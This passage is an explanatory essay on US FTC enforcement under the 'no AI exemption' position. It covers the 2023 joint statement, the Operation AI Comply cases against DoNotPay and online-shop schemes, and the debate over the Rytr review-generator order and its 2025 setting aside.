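# The FTC's "no AI exemption" stance, Operation AI Comply and the setting aside of the Rytr order

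## The claim that existing law already covers AI

"No AI exemption" is a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) slogan for the position that laws older than modern AI apply to the companies that build, sell and use it. The FTC, the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, took that position with three other federal agencies in a joint statement on 25 April 2023. On 25 September 2024 it acted on the position with five cases, which it called Operation AI Comply. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled its order in one of those cases, against the writing tool Rytr. During 2026 it used the same statute against leading AI developers.

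### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Congress created the FTC in 1914. The agency has five seats for commissioners, and the President names one commissioner as chair. Its broadest consumer-protection power is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which since 1938 has banned unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The ban does not mention any product or technology. It covers most of the economy, though Congress left banks and some other industries to other regulators. Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and the FTC needs to prove only one of them.

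Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. A used-car dealer who tells buyers that a repaired wreck has never been in a crash meets this test. The FTC does not have to prove that he meant to mislead anyone or that any buyer lost money. Implied claims are harder to prove. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom on a later FTC proposal about AI, points out that the 1983 policy requires outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand an implied claim, unless its meaning is evident from the representation itself. A chatbot company that never promised accuracy may still have implied it, but the FTC might have to show that customers drew that conclusion.

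A practice can be unfair even if the company says nothing false. Under a test Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. For example, a phone company might add a small charge to a million monthly bills for a service nobody ordered. The charges add up to a substantial injury, customers cannot reasonably avoid a charge they had no part in, and the practice benefits only the company. Congress also allowed the FTC to consider public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the main basis for a finding.

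### What the FTC can do about a violation

Many Section 5 cases end in a consent order, a settlement that a company signs without a court ruling on whether it broke the law. The order binds only that company. Competitors may study it for hints of what the FTC dislikes, but it sets no precedent for later court cases. The terms can still be severe. In 2021 the FTC made a photo-app developer destroy algorithms trained on data the developer should not have collected, and in 2022 it made the company formerly known as Weight Watchers do the same.

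Existing law is weakest on financial penalties, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek civil penalties, now above $50,000 per violation, when a company breaks an order it is already under or one of the FTC's specific rules. It can also seek them from a company that knew the FTC had already found the same practice unlawful, but Congress excluded consent orders from that route, so settlements about AI do not expose other companies to fines.

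For decades the FTC won refunds for victims under Section 13(b) of the Act, which lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday-lending business that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that permission to seek an injunction does not include permission to seek money. The FTC is left mostly with Section 19, which is slower. It must either prove that the company broke a rule, or first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement, but they now risk less by refusing. Congress had not reversed the ruling five years later. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), the law firm Kelley Drye's account of a hearing that April,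 lists a bipartisan push to restore the power among the things to watch for.

### The joint statement of April 2023

Four officials signed the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*: Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC; Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB); Kristen Clarke, head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division; and Charlotte Burrows, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles workplace discrimination. They defined "automated systems" as software and algorithmic processes, including AI, that people use to automate workflows or to help them complete tasks or make decisions. This definition is broad enough to include a twenty-year-old program for sorting job applications. The breadth fits the argument that the law applies regardless of the technology used,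 because that argument doesn't depend on what counts as AI.

Each agency then named laws of its own. The CFPB pointed to consumer financial law, particularly lenders' duty to give reasons when they turn an applicant down. It had warned in a 2022 circular that lenders cannot avoid this duty by saying their model is too complex, opaque or new to explain. The Civil Rights Division cited its brief arguing that the Fair Housing Act covers tenant-screening algorithms. The EEOC cited its guidance on how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. The FTC said a company might violate the FTC Act by using automated tools with discriminatory impacts, by making unsubstantiated claims about AI, or by deploying AI without first assessing and reducing its risks.

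Nearly all the rest of the document is about discrimination. The officials traced it to unrepresentative or historically biased data, to "black box" systems whose fairness nobody can check, and to developers who misjudge the setting in which others will use their product. They closed by pledging to use their powers vigorously. According to a note underneath, the statement creates no new rights or obligations and "is not enforceable".

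The phrase "no AI exemption" does not appear in the joint statement. The closest wording is that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". The phrase comes from Khan's remarks in the FTC's press release of the same day, where she said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The CFPB printed the same quotation in its own release, next to remarks by the other three signatories. The difference matters a little because Khan also spoke of AI tools that "turbocharge fraud", a subject the joint statement barely covers. Operation AI Comply, which was about deceptive business claims rather than bias, reflects her remarks more than the joint statement.

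### Three claims in one slogan

Khan used the line again in January 2024, in remarks posted on the FTC's website. She applied it to companies that sell access to AI models and deceive users about how they collect data, and to companies that deceptively change their terms of service. Mintz (2024) reports that in March an audience member asked her when the law should treat the same act differently because someone used AI to do it. She answered that price fixing and fraud are illegal, and that using AI "doesn't get you some type of free pass".

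In that form, the slogan means only that AI users get no immunity, which is hard to dispute. Section 5 does not mention technology, so a company cannot escape it by pointing to the technology it used. The parties also agree on this point. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican who succeeded Khan as chair, told lawmakers in April 2026 that the FTC would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-facilitated fraud, according to *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026).

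The claim that existing law reaches every harm AI can do is much larger, and the fact that a statute doesn't mention AI cannot support it. A law that treats AI like everything else has the same gaps for AI as for everything else. A developer who openly warns that a model is unreliable has probably deceived nobody about its reliability. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has suffered a real loss, but it is not obvious that a consumer-protection statute was meant to prevent it. Ferguson drew a limit of this kind at the same hearing when he argued that the FTC should not be an overarching regulator for AI.

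Federal laws against employment discrimination bind employers, unions and employment agencies. Three years after four federal agencies announced that existing law applies to AI, it is still unsettled how far those laws bind a company that only sells screening software, and the question is now in litigation. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability after applying without success for more than 100 jobs through its platform. According to the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026), a federal court refused to dismiss the case in July 2024, and in May 2025 let the age claims go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday disclosed that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software.

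The claim that agencies will enforce the law against AI is a separate one, made as a pledge at the end of the joint statement. It was only a promise by the four officials who held office in April 2023, all of whom had left those offices by early February 2025.

### What the four agencies did next

Most of the changes since the statement concern disparate-impact liability, which applies when a practice falls harder on one group, without proof that anyone intended it to. The alternative, disparate treatment, requires intent. The choice between them is close to decisive for AI, because the sources of discrimination that the four officials listed (skewed data, opaque models and designers' bad assumptions) can all make a system discriminate without anyone wanting it to. On 23 April 2025, almost two years after the statement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies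 to "deprioritize" enforcing laws to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability.

The EEOC had already taken its AI guidance off its website on 27 January 2025, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). TechTarget reports that the agency explained that the new administration had rescinded the Biden-era orders on AI and that the documents had to be consistent with Trump's orders. When the National Law Review checked in March 2026, the pages were still missing, except for a landing page on AI and disability with broken links.

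That guidance never had binding force, so its removal changed no employer's duties. The enforcement plan that the EEOC approved on 4 June 2026 probably matters more, since it replaced one that had named AI in hiring as a priority. Mayer Brown's *EEOC Releases New National Enforcement Plan, Reorienting Agency Priorities* (2026) notes that the agency cannot amend the anti-discrimination statutes, but it can decide what its staff pursue. Intentional discrimination now comes ahead of disparate impact, according to Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Issues New Enforcement Plan for Fiscal Years 2025-2029*. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democratic president, objected that employers are using more AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". Seyfarth expects in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the EEOC will have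 more trouble even investigating algorithmic hiring now that it cannot rely mainly on statistical disparities.

The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had joined the statement, but on 9 June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The Justice Department explained that an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. A rejected applicant who cannot see inside a vendor's model would struggle to do either.

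The opinion does not bind courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that they can still lose a disparate-impact case under Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include the theory. The EEOC has meanwhile asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the agency's decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

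The CFPB went further and changed its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. The old text said that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new text states that the Act provides for no disparate-impact liability. By the time the final rule took effect on 21 July 2026, the bureau had already told Congress that it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, which a credit-scoring model is unlikely to provide. The rule does not change the duty to give rejected applicants reasons, so the point about opaque models in the CFPB's part of the joint statement still has a basis in the statute.

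The FTC moved last, giving up disparate-impact claims under both Section 5 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in a policy statement of 7 August 2026. It also gave up the position that unfairness under Section 5 covers discrimination at all, a reversal that Consumer Finance Monitor considers just as significant. Khan's FTC had taken that position against Passport Automotive Group, a car-dealership company, and the joint statement linked to her opinion in that case when describing the FTC's powers. Ferguson argues that disparate-impact liability pushes businesses into race-based decisions to protect themselves, and that the FTC "never had authority" to impose it. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* sets this beside Khan's remark in 2024 that every court to face the question had accepted disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity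 Act. The FTC will still bring disparate-treatment claims in lending, and it concedes in a footnote to the new policy that the change does not preempt other federal, state or local laws.

None of this created an exemption for AI. The agencies narrowed what they will enforce against everyone, so a lender that uses a neural network is no better or worse off relative to one that uses a paper form. Khan's 2023 statement is still true, but the agencies' enforcement now protects fewer people.

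The joint statement seems never to have been formally withdrawn, though by its own terms it is unenforceable and so hardly needs repealing. The FTC still has it online. The EEOC removed the AI page that had carried its joint enforcement statements, but an archive from January 2025 preserves the EEOC's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2025). The statement is out of date as a guide to what the four agencies will do about biased algorithms. The FTC no longer backs its warning about discriminatory tools, while its warning about unsubstantiated claims for AI, a single clause in 2023, has become the core of its AI enforcement.

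## False claims about what an AI product can do

Four of the five cases in Operation AI Comply, the FTC's sweep of September 2024, mainly concerned what a company had told its own customers. DoNotPay had advertised an AI lawyer, while Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine had promised that AI would help people earn large incomes from online shops. The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing tool, and the FTC accused it of giving subscribers the means to deceive other people with fake reviews. The commissioners voted 5–0 in each of the first four cases and 3–2 in Rytr's (FTC, 2024).

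The sweep included a lawsuit the FTC had already filed in June, against FBA Machine. The agency presented the five cases as building on earlier ones, such as its action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in stores. DoNotPay and Rytr had agreed to settle by the day of the announcement. The other three companies were fighting lawsuits in federal court, where judges had temporarily halted their businesses and put them under receivers.

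### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that helped people with parking tickets, demand letters and small-claims suits, at one point charging $36 every two months. It called the service "the world's first robot lawyer". The company settled, so no court ruled on the case, but the FTC's *Complaint* is detailed enough to analyze each element of deception.

The FTC first had to identify what DoNotPay's advertising claimed, because "robot lawyer" alone could pass for a joke or a slogan. The agency read the advertising as promising that the service operated like a human lawyer, applied the relevant law to each subscriber's situation, and used legal expertise to avoid complications such as a missed time limit. DoNotPay's web pages made this reading easy to defend. They offered an "ironclad" demand letter tailored to the customer's case, and they told people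 considering suing over an assault that having DoNotPay's expertise was easier than acting alone. The website also displayed praise credited to the *Los Angeles Times* that actually came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's platform for young writers.

The representation also had to be likely to mislead. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay's claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and "unsubstantiated" matters most for AI. Ensor (2024) reminded companies in *Operation AI Comply*, a post on the FTC's business blog, that the agency expects sellers to have a reasonable basis for any claim about a product. Advertising a capability without evidence can therefore be deceptive even if the product might turn out to have it, so the FTC did not have to measure how far the chatbot fell short of a lawyer. It alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the legal features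 worked like a lawyer, that employees had not checked the quality of what most of those features produced, and that the company had no attorneys to do the checking.

Some of the FTC's allegations about the product are hard to reconcile with DoNotPay's advertising. The FTC alleged that the service relied partly on a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT and that no component had been trained on a comprehensive, current body of American law. It also alleged that a subscriber suing over an assault could describe the incident only in a short phrase. If she typed further questions or concerns, the chatbot replied with a stock message about updating her profile. The demand letter she received was half a page long.

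The reasonable-consumer and materiality requirements were easy to meet. People who use a legal service because they lack legal knowledge cannot easily judge its letters, and the FTC's 1983 policy presumes that express claims are material. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, added that customers had probably lost more than their fees, because they had likely relied on inadequate contracts and ineffective legal filings.

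According to the FTC, two other DoNotPay claims were untrue. The company said it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. It also advertised features to ordinary members that their subscriptions did not include.

### What DoNotPay can still sell

The FTC made the settlement final in January 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations and had to pay $193,000. For 20 years it may not claim that its service works like a lawyer or any other professional unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Such evidence includes tests or other material that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The restriction also covers fields DoNotPay never entered, including medicine, accounting and translation.

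DoNotPay also had to email customers who had signed up between 2021 and 2023. The FTC's announcement described this notice as a warning about the limits of the legal features, but the text attached to the order is milder. It tells customers that the FTC considers some of the advertising false or unsupported and that DoNotPay has agreed to change it. It does not advise them to have their old contracts or letters checked.

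The order lets DoNotPay keep selling the same chatbot without testing it, as long as it describes the service accurately. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC for stricter terms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted disclaimers about possible errors, an explanation of how the AI works and limits on data collection. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before release and throughout the product's life, along with audits from the developer of the underlying AI. The FTC (2025) declined both requests, mainly because it thought the existing terms fitted the allegations, which concerned what DoNotPay had claimed.

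So DoNotPay has to test its chatbot only if it wants to claim that the chatbot performs as well as a lawyer. This has an advantage over a fixed technical standard, because the order isn't tied to one view of what AI can do. If a fair test showed that its chatbot matched practising lawyers, DoNotPay could advertise a robot lawyer again.

### Three schemes selling online shops

Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine sold business opportunities, in which a customer pays up front for help starting a business. The businesses were online shops, and the companies claimed AI would help the shops make money.

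| | Ascend Ecom | Ecommerce Empire Builders | FBA Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Tens of thousands of dollars, and as much again for stock | Almost $2,000 for training; up to $35,000 for a shop | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Promise | Five-figure monthly income by the second year | $10,000 a month | A "7-figure business", with refunds guaranteed |
| Alleged losses | At least $25 million | No total announced | More than $15.9 million |
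| Judgment | $25 million | $9,786,124 | $15,768,702 |

The FTC alleged that these profits rarely or never appeared. In all three cases it invoked two laws besides Section 5. The Business Opportunity Rule requires sellers to disclose certain information and to have evidence for their earnings claims. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 bars standard contract terms that stop customers from posting reviews. Ascend, for example, allegedly threatened to withhold its "guaranteed buyback" from customers who had criticised it online.

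After *AMG*, the FTC can win refunds in court more easily if it proves that a company broke a rule, such as the Business Opportunity Rule. That rule isn't specific to AI. The definition of a business opportunity in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* against FBA Machine still covers vending machines and payment for stuffing envelopes at home. The FTC cited no comparable rule against DoNotPay, so winning money in that case would have been harder if the company had refused to settle.

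All three companies settled in 2025, after Ferguson replaced Khan as chair, and the commissioners approved each settlement 3–0. The owners accepted permanent bans on selling business opportunities. According to the FTC, Ascend's owners had to hand over bank accounts and the proceeds of property sales, and the owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders gave up assets including rental properties and luxury watches. Customers will get back less than the judgment amounts because the FTC agreed to suspend part of each judgment when the defendants could not pay in full. The whole sum becomes due if the defendants lied about their finances.

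### Support from both parties

Ferguson voted for the DoNotPay case on the same day he dissented in Rytr. In his concurrence he called the case "a great example" of enforcing Section 5 against businesses that deceive people about generative AI. He also warned against mistaking it for "the regulation of AI qua AI", a power he thinks Congress never gave the FTC. He thought the agency was holding an AI company to the standards of honesty that apply in every industry. He had no objection to a computer system that gives accurate legal advice, or to one that does less and is honestly advertised.

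Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, wrote a separate statement that Khan joined. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) hoped that AI would make many services cheaper and argued that removing deception lets honest firms compete. This reasoning largely explains the unanimous vote. A commissioner who distrusts AI regulation can punish a false advertisement without telling any developer how to build a model, and can see the case as protecting honest AI companies from dishonest rivals. For Khan, the same case showed that AI companies had no exemption from the law.

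The agreement survived the change of leadership at the FTC. In December 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador voted 2–0 to cancel the Rytr order, but the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cited DoNotPay as an example of enforcement that would continue. By then, support for the theory no longer depended on the Democrats who had started the sweep.

### Later cases

In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The agency alleged that the company lacked evidence for its claim that the software had no gender or racial bias, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people instead of the millions it advertised. The case matters more since the FTC gave up disparate-impact claims in 2026, because a company that advertises an unbiased algorithm still needs evidence for that claim.

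Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, settled with the FTC in April 2025. It had advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content.

Click Profit was closer to the shop schemes in the original sweep. According to the FTC, as quoted by PPC Land, it falsely promised customers guaranteed passive income from "cutting-edge AI technology" and exclusive brand partnerships. Customers had paid millions of dollars. The FTC sued four people and eight companies in March 2025 and later announced a settlement that bans the operators from the industry and requires them to surrender cash, real estate and personal property.

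### Ordinary fraud with an AI label

A sceptic could say that most of this has little to do with AI. Ensor nearly conceded this when she called the three shop schemes "oldies but not-so-goodies". If Ascend had credited its profits to something other than AI, the FTC could have brought nearly the same case over unsupported earnings claims, unpaid refunds and threats against reviewers. The order that settled the case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), has a clause forbidding false claims that AI will increase revenue. The next clause forbids misstating any other material fact about any product, which would probably have covered false AI claims anyway.

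The FTC's defenders can accept all of this. Ensor's summary was that "a lie in robot's clothing is still a lie", and if AI gives nobody an exemption, cases about AI should look like any other cases. The shop schemes did not involve problems that AI creates, so they leave open whether old law can handle such problems.

DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Workado are better evidence on that question. The alleged deception there was about the technology itself, so the FTC had to examine training data, testing and error rates. An old statute about deceptive practices was adequate for checking whether Workado's text detector worked as advertised.

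### Harm without a false claim

The deception theory covers only what a company claims about its product. If a company sold DoNotPay's chatbot with a prominent notice that nobody had tested it and that it often got the law wrong, the FTC would struggle to show deception, even though a customer who lost a case because of a bad letter would be just as badly off as a DoNotPay subscriber. The question is harder when a company says nothing about accuracy, and the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy has reopened the argument over what a chatbot company implies.

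The theory does not cover some harms because the victim did not buy anything. In remarks two days after the sweep, Ferguson (2024) gave the example of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. He considered a deepfake that invents a celebrity's endorsement of a product to be a matter for the FTC. Other deepfakes can badly hurt the people they depict, but not necessarily as consumers, and he urged the agency not to stretch its authority to reach them.

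Enforcement also comes late. The State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021, and in January 2022 the company promised to stop calling its service a robot lawyer. According to the FTC, it was still using the term in late 2023. The federal order became final more than three years after the state investigation began. The $193,000 payment was modest for a company that had advertised nationwide.

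## Liability for an AI tool that others could misuse: the Rytr case

The FTC accused Rytr of selling a tool that would help its customers lie to other people, not of lying to those customers itself. Of the five cases in Operation AI Comply, only this one raised the question of when an AI company is liable for what others might do with its product.

### The review generator

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts and story plots. In April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review". A user chose a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed in a name and a title, and received up to three versions of the text to copy. Every account included all 43 use cases, and users could generate unlimited output for $29 a month.

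The FTC objected in its complaint to the details the tool made up. One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool returned a review in which a thrilled dog owner said their pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another entered a few words about a roof inspection by a local company and got a testimonial from a supposed roofer who had been hiring that company for over two years.

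According to the complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews, 114 over 1,000 and 630 over 100. One generated more than 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another more than 83,000 for packing and moving services. A subscriber with a business email address generated thousands for a business of the same name. The FTC did not allege that anyone had published any of these reviews, and much of the later argument concerns that omission.

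The FTC brought two charges against Rytr. The first, "means and instrumentalities," rested on the theory that a firm violates Section 5 by supplying others with the means to deceive consumers. The second, unfairness, rested on the claim that the tool was likely to flood the market with fake reviews.

Rytr had already withdrawn the feature when the FTC announced the case, and it settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order of 16 December 2024 barred Rytr for 20 years from selling or promoting any service dedicated to, or advertised for, generating consumer reviews or testimonials. The company did not have to pay anything and could keep selling its other writing tools.

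### The case for holding Rytr liable

A customer review is useful because it reports somebody's experience, and Rytr's tool made up the experience. The majority therefore argued that a review would "almost certainly be false" for any user who copied and posted it. On this view, the tool produced false reviews in ordinary use. The majority concluded that the tool had "no or de minimis" legitimate use and would probably serve only to help subscribers post fake reviews. It also reasoned that shoppers could not protect themselves, because the reviews looked real, and that honest businesses would lose sales to dishonest ones.

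Two consumer groups added support for this argument when the FTC asked for public comments. Consumer Reports (2024) found an archived Rytr page that explained how to produce a review in "four easy steps", none of which was editing. An honest customer would have had to cut most of the invented details and add real ones, so it is unclear how the draft would have helped. Truth in Advertising (2024) pointed out that Rytr marketed itself to companies and marketers, and that consumers have no economic reason to buy a tool for writing their own honest reviews. But consumers could get the review feature without buying Rytr for that purpose, which weakens the last point. The free version included the feature, as did the accounts of people who had subscribed for help with emails.

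On the lack of a published review, Consumer Reports answered that the unfairness test covers practices "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC doesn't have to wait for injury to occur. It compared Rytr with Qchex, a service that let customers create checks on any bank account number without showing that they controlled the account. The FTC sued Qchex for unfairness and won. But Qchex had faced actual complaints of fraud, whereas the FTC never identified a victim of a Rytr review.

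Trade groups and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the FTC was punishing a company for offering something others could misuse. In its replies, the FTC (2024) said the case was limited to its facts, particularly the minimal input, the unlimited output and the subscribers who generated thousands of reviews. It denied having concluded that every company offering to generate reviews would break the law. But the order was broader than those facts, because it barred Rytr from selling any review-writing service, even one that asked the reviewer for every detail and added nothing. Consumer groups asked the FTC to go beyond the ban and also make Rytr restrict prompts clearly written for bulk generation, but the FTC declined. Without the ban, that restriction might have dealt with the heaviest users while still allowing honest drafting.

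### Ferguson's dissent

The two Republican commissioners split the issues between their statements, and each joined the other's. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, challenged the means-and-instrumentalities charge. He began by noting that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr had made any misleading statement.

The theory comes from a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, a clothing company that sold falsely labelled wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops buying its clothes knew the labels were wrong. The Court held it responsible anyway, since it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. Later courts applied the theory to makers of punch boards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries.

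Ferguson thought Rytr's tool was different because a consumer could use it to draft an honest review. If a possible unlawful use were enough, he argued, the makers of pencils, paper, printers and smartphones would all be violating Section 5. He found the same principle in copyright law, where the Supreme Court refused in 1984 to hold Sony liable for a video recorder that had lawful uses but could also be used to copy television programmes illegally.

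The pencil comparison misses part of the majority's case. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's tool could supply claims of its own, such as that the reviewer was a roofer with two years' experience of the company. Ferguson's stronger objection was the lack of evidence. He conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use, or almost none. That narrows the disagreement to how people actually used the tool, and the FTC offered little evidence on this. The complaint does not give the total number of people who used the review feature, so the heavy users could have been most of them or a tiny fraction. Rytr claimed on its website that the service as a whole had more than eight million users.

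Ferguson would hold the supplier of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient would use the tool to violate Section 5. His main example was *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963). A clockmaker licensed its famous name to another company, which used it to pass off clocks as the clockmaker's own. The clockmaker was liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing.

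He also objected on free speech grounds, warning that a theory of liability that covers writing tools would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review. Consumer Reports replied that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. It does not protect a fake review posted to sell handbags, but the order also stopped Rytr from helping people write truthful reviews.

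These arguments reflected Ferguson's view that AI gives the FTC no extra authority. "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI," he wrote. He thought the law should punish people who cheat with generative AI exactly as it would if they used "quill and parchment". This is close to Khan's slogan, which meant that using AI doesn't exempt a company from the law.

### Holyoak's dissent

Holyoak (2024) addressed unfairness in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She doubted that any injury was likely, because the FTC could not point to one false review that had reached a consumer. "Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm," she wrote. The statute is less strict, since likely harm is enough, but a prediction of harm still needs evidence. She acknowledged in a footnote that some of the bulk drafts seemed likely to have been fake if anyone had used them.

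She also accused the majority of ignoring the tool's benefits. It saved time and might have prompted people to write reviews they would otherwise have skipped. Even a wrong detail could help, since a dog owner who read the invented line about reduced shedding might remember that her dog was shedding more and warn other buyers. This is possible, but it seems an unlikely way to use a tool that cost some customers $29 a month. Holyoak's better evidence was that Rytr offered up to three versions at once, which makes more sense if users were meant to compare drafts.

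Her broadest objection was that the FTC should not use settlements to get results a court would probably refuse, because other companies read the settlements and change their behaviour. Rytr, for example, had little reason to pay lawyers to fight. It had earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023 and had already dropped the feature, and the settlement cost it no money. Because it settled, no judge examined the FTC's theory.

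### When the FTC now accepts liability for a tool

On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the order. It listed three situations in which means-and-instrumentalities liability may apply, and found that the complaint against Rytr described none of them. The list may not be complete, because the FTC wrote "at least three".

A supplier may be liable for giving sellers deceptive marketing material that they pass on to consumers. Manufacturers have lost such cases over misleading list prices that shops repeated. The commissioners found no allegation that Rytr itself had created deceptive material, only that its customers might have used the tool to do so. This reasoning is too hasty for generative AI, because the customer typed "dog shampoo" and Rytr's software wrote the rest. Holyoak had argued that the drafts belonged to the users, who chose the tone and decided what to post. That may be right,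 but the commissioners did not explain in the 2025 order why text written by a company's own system doesn't count as created by the company.

A company can also be liable for supplying an inherently deceptive product, and the punch boards are the standard example. The commissioners wrote that a product with a "pro-consumer, legitimate use" cannot be inherently deceptive, and that the complaint itself acknowledged such a use, producing an editable first draft. The paragraph they cited describes a service that generates "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", and it acknowledges no such use. The idea of an editable draft came from the dissents.

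Their test may also be stricter than the old cases. Holyoak's footnotes cite a 1960 decision that upheld the FTC's findings against punch boards "designed and used primarily" for lotteries. If "primarily" is enough, the seller of a product that most people buy for fraud could be liable even if a few people use it honestly.

Finally, a supplier may be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the person receiving its product will use it to violate Section 5. The commissioners accepted that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the 2024 complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone was using them unlawfully or publishing them at all. This criticism of the complaint is hard to answer, but it is less convincing when applied to the underlying facts. The commissioners did not discuss the business apparently reviewing itself, or the 83,000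 reviews of moving services, far more than any one customer could have written from experience. Consumer Reports had argued that such figures gave Rytr every reason to expect deception, and a better-drafted complaint might have won on that basis.

The unfairness charge failed for much the same reasons Holyoak had given in dissent. The commissioners found that the complaint did not adequately allege likely injury, and they counted the tool's speed and ease of use as benefits.

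### What the AI Action Plan changed

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, following an executive order that President Trump signed that January. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) quotes the plan's instruction to the FTC in full. The agency was to review investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure that they did not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It was also to review its existing orders, settlements and injunctions and, where appropriate, try to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden. Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* notes that the White House did not define an undue burden.

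The FTC could reopen the case without the plan because Section 5(b) of the FTC Act already lets it set aside an order when facts or law have changed, or when the public interest requires it. Normally the company gets notice and 30 days to respond, but Rytr consented and gave up that right. Ferguson and Meador, the only two commissioners at the time, then approved setting aside the order. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify the order rather than set it aside.

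The commissioners found that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5. They reasoned that the order therefore corrected no violation and gave consumers no benefit, so any burden it placed on innovation was undue. They cited no evidence of how the ban had burdened Rytr or any other developer, because their reasoning did not require it.

The plan prompted the review but did not change the law, since a White House policy document cannot amend Section 5. The commissioners cited no new facts about Rytr, and their legal arguments were mostly those that Ferguson and Holyoak had made ten months before the plan existed. The change was in who held the majority. The commissioners also avoided the harder question in the President's instruction, which is whether the FTC should cancel an order that corrects a real violation because the order slows AI development. Rytr therefore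 gives a company under such an order only limited reason to expect the same result.

No court has endorsed either position. Rytr had little reason to contest the order in 2024, and nobody in the proceeding had a reason to defend it in 2025. A later commission could revive the theory, and its case would be stronger with evidence that reviews generated with the tool had been published.

### Pursuing the people who post fake reviews

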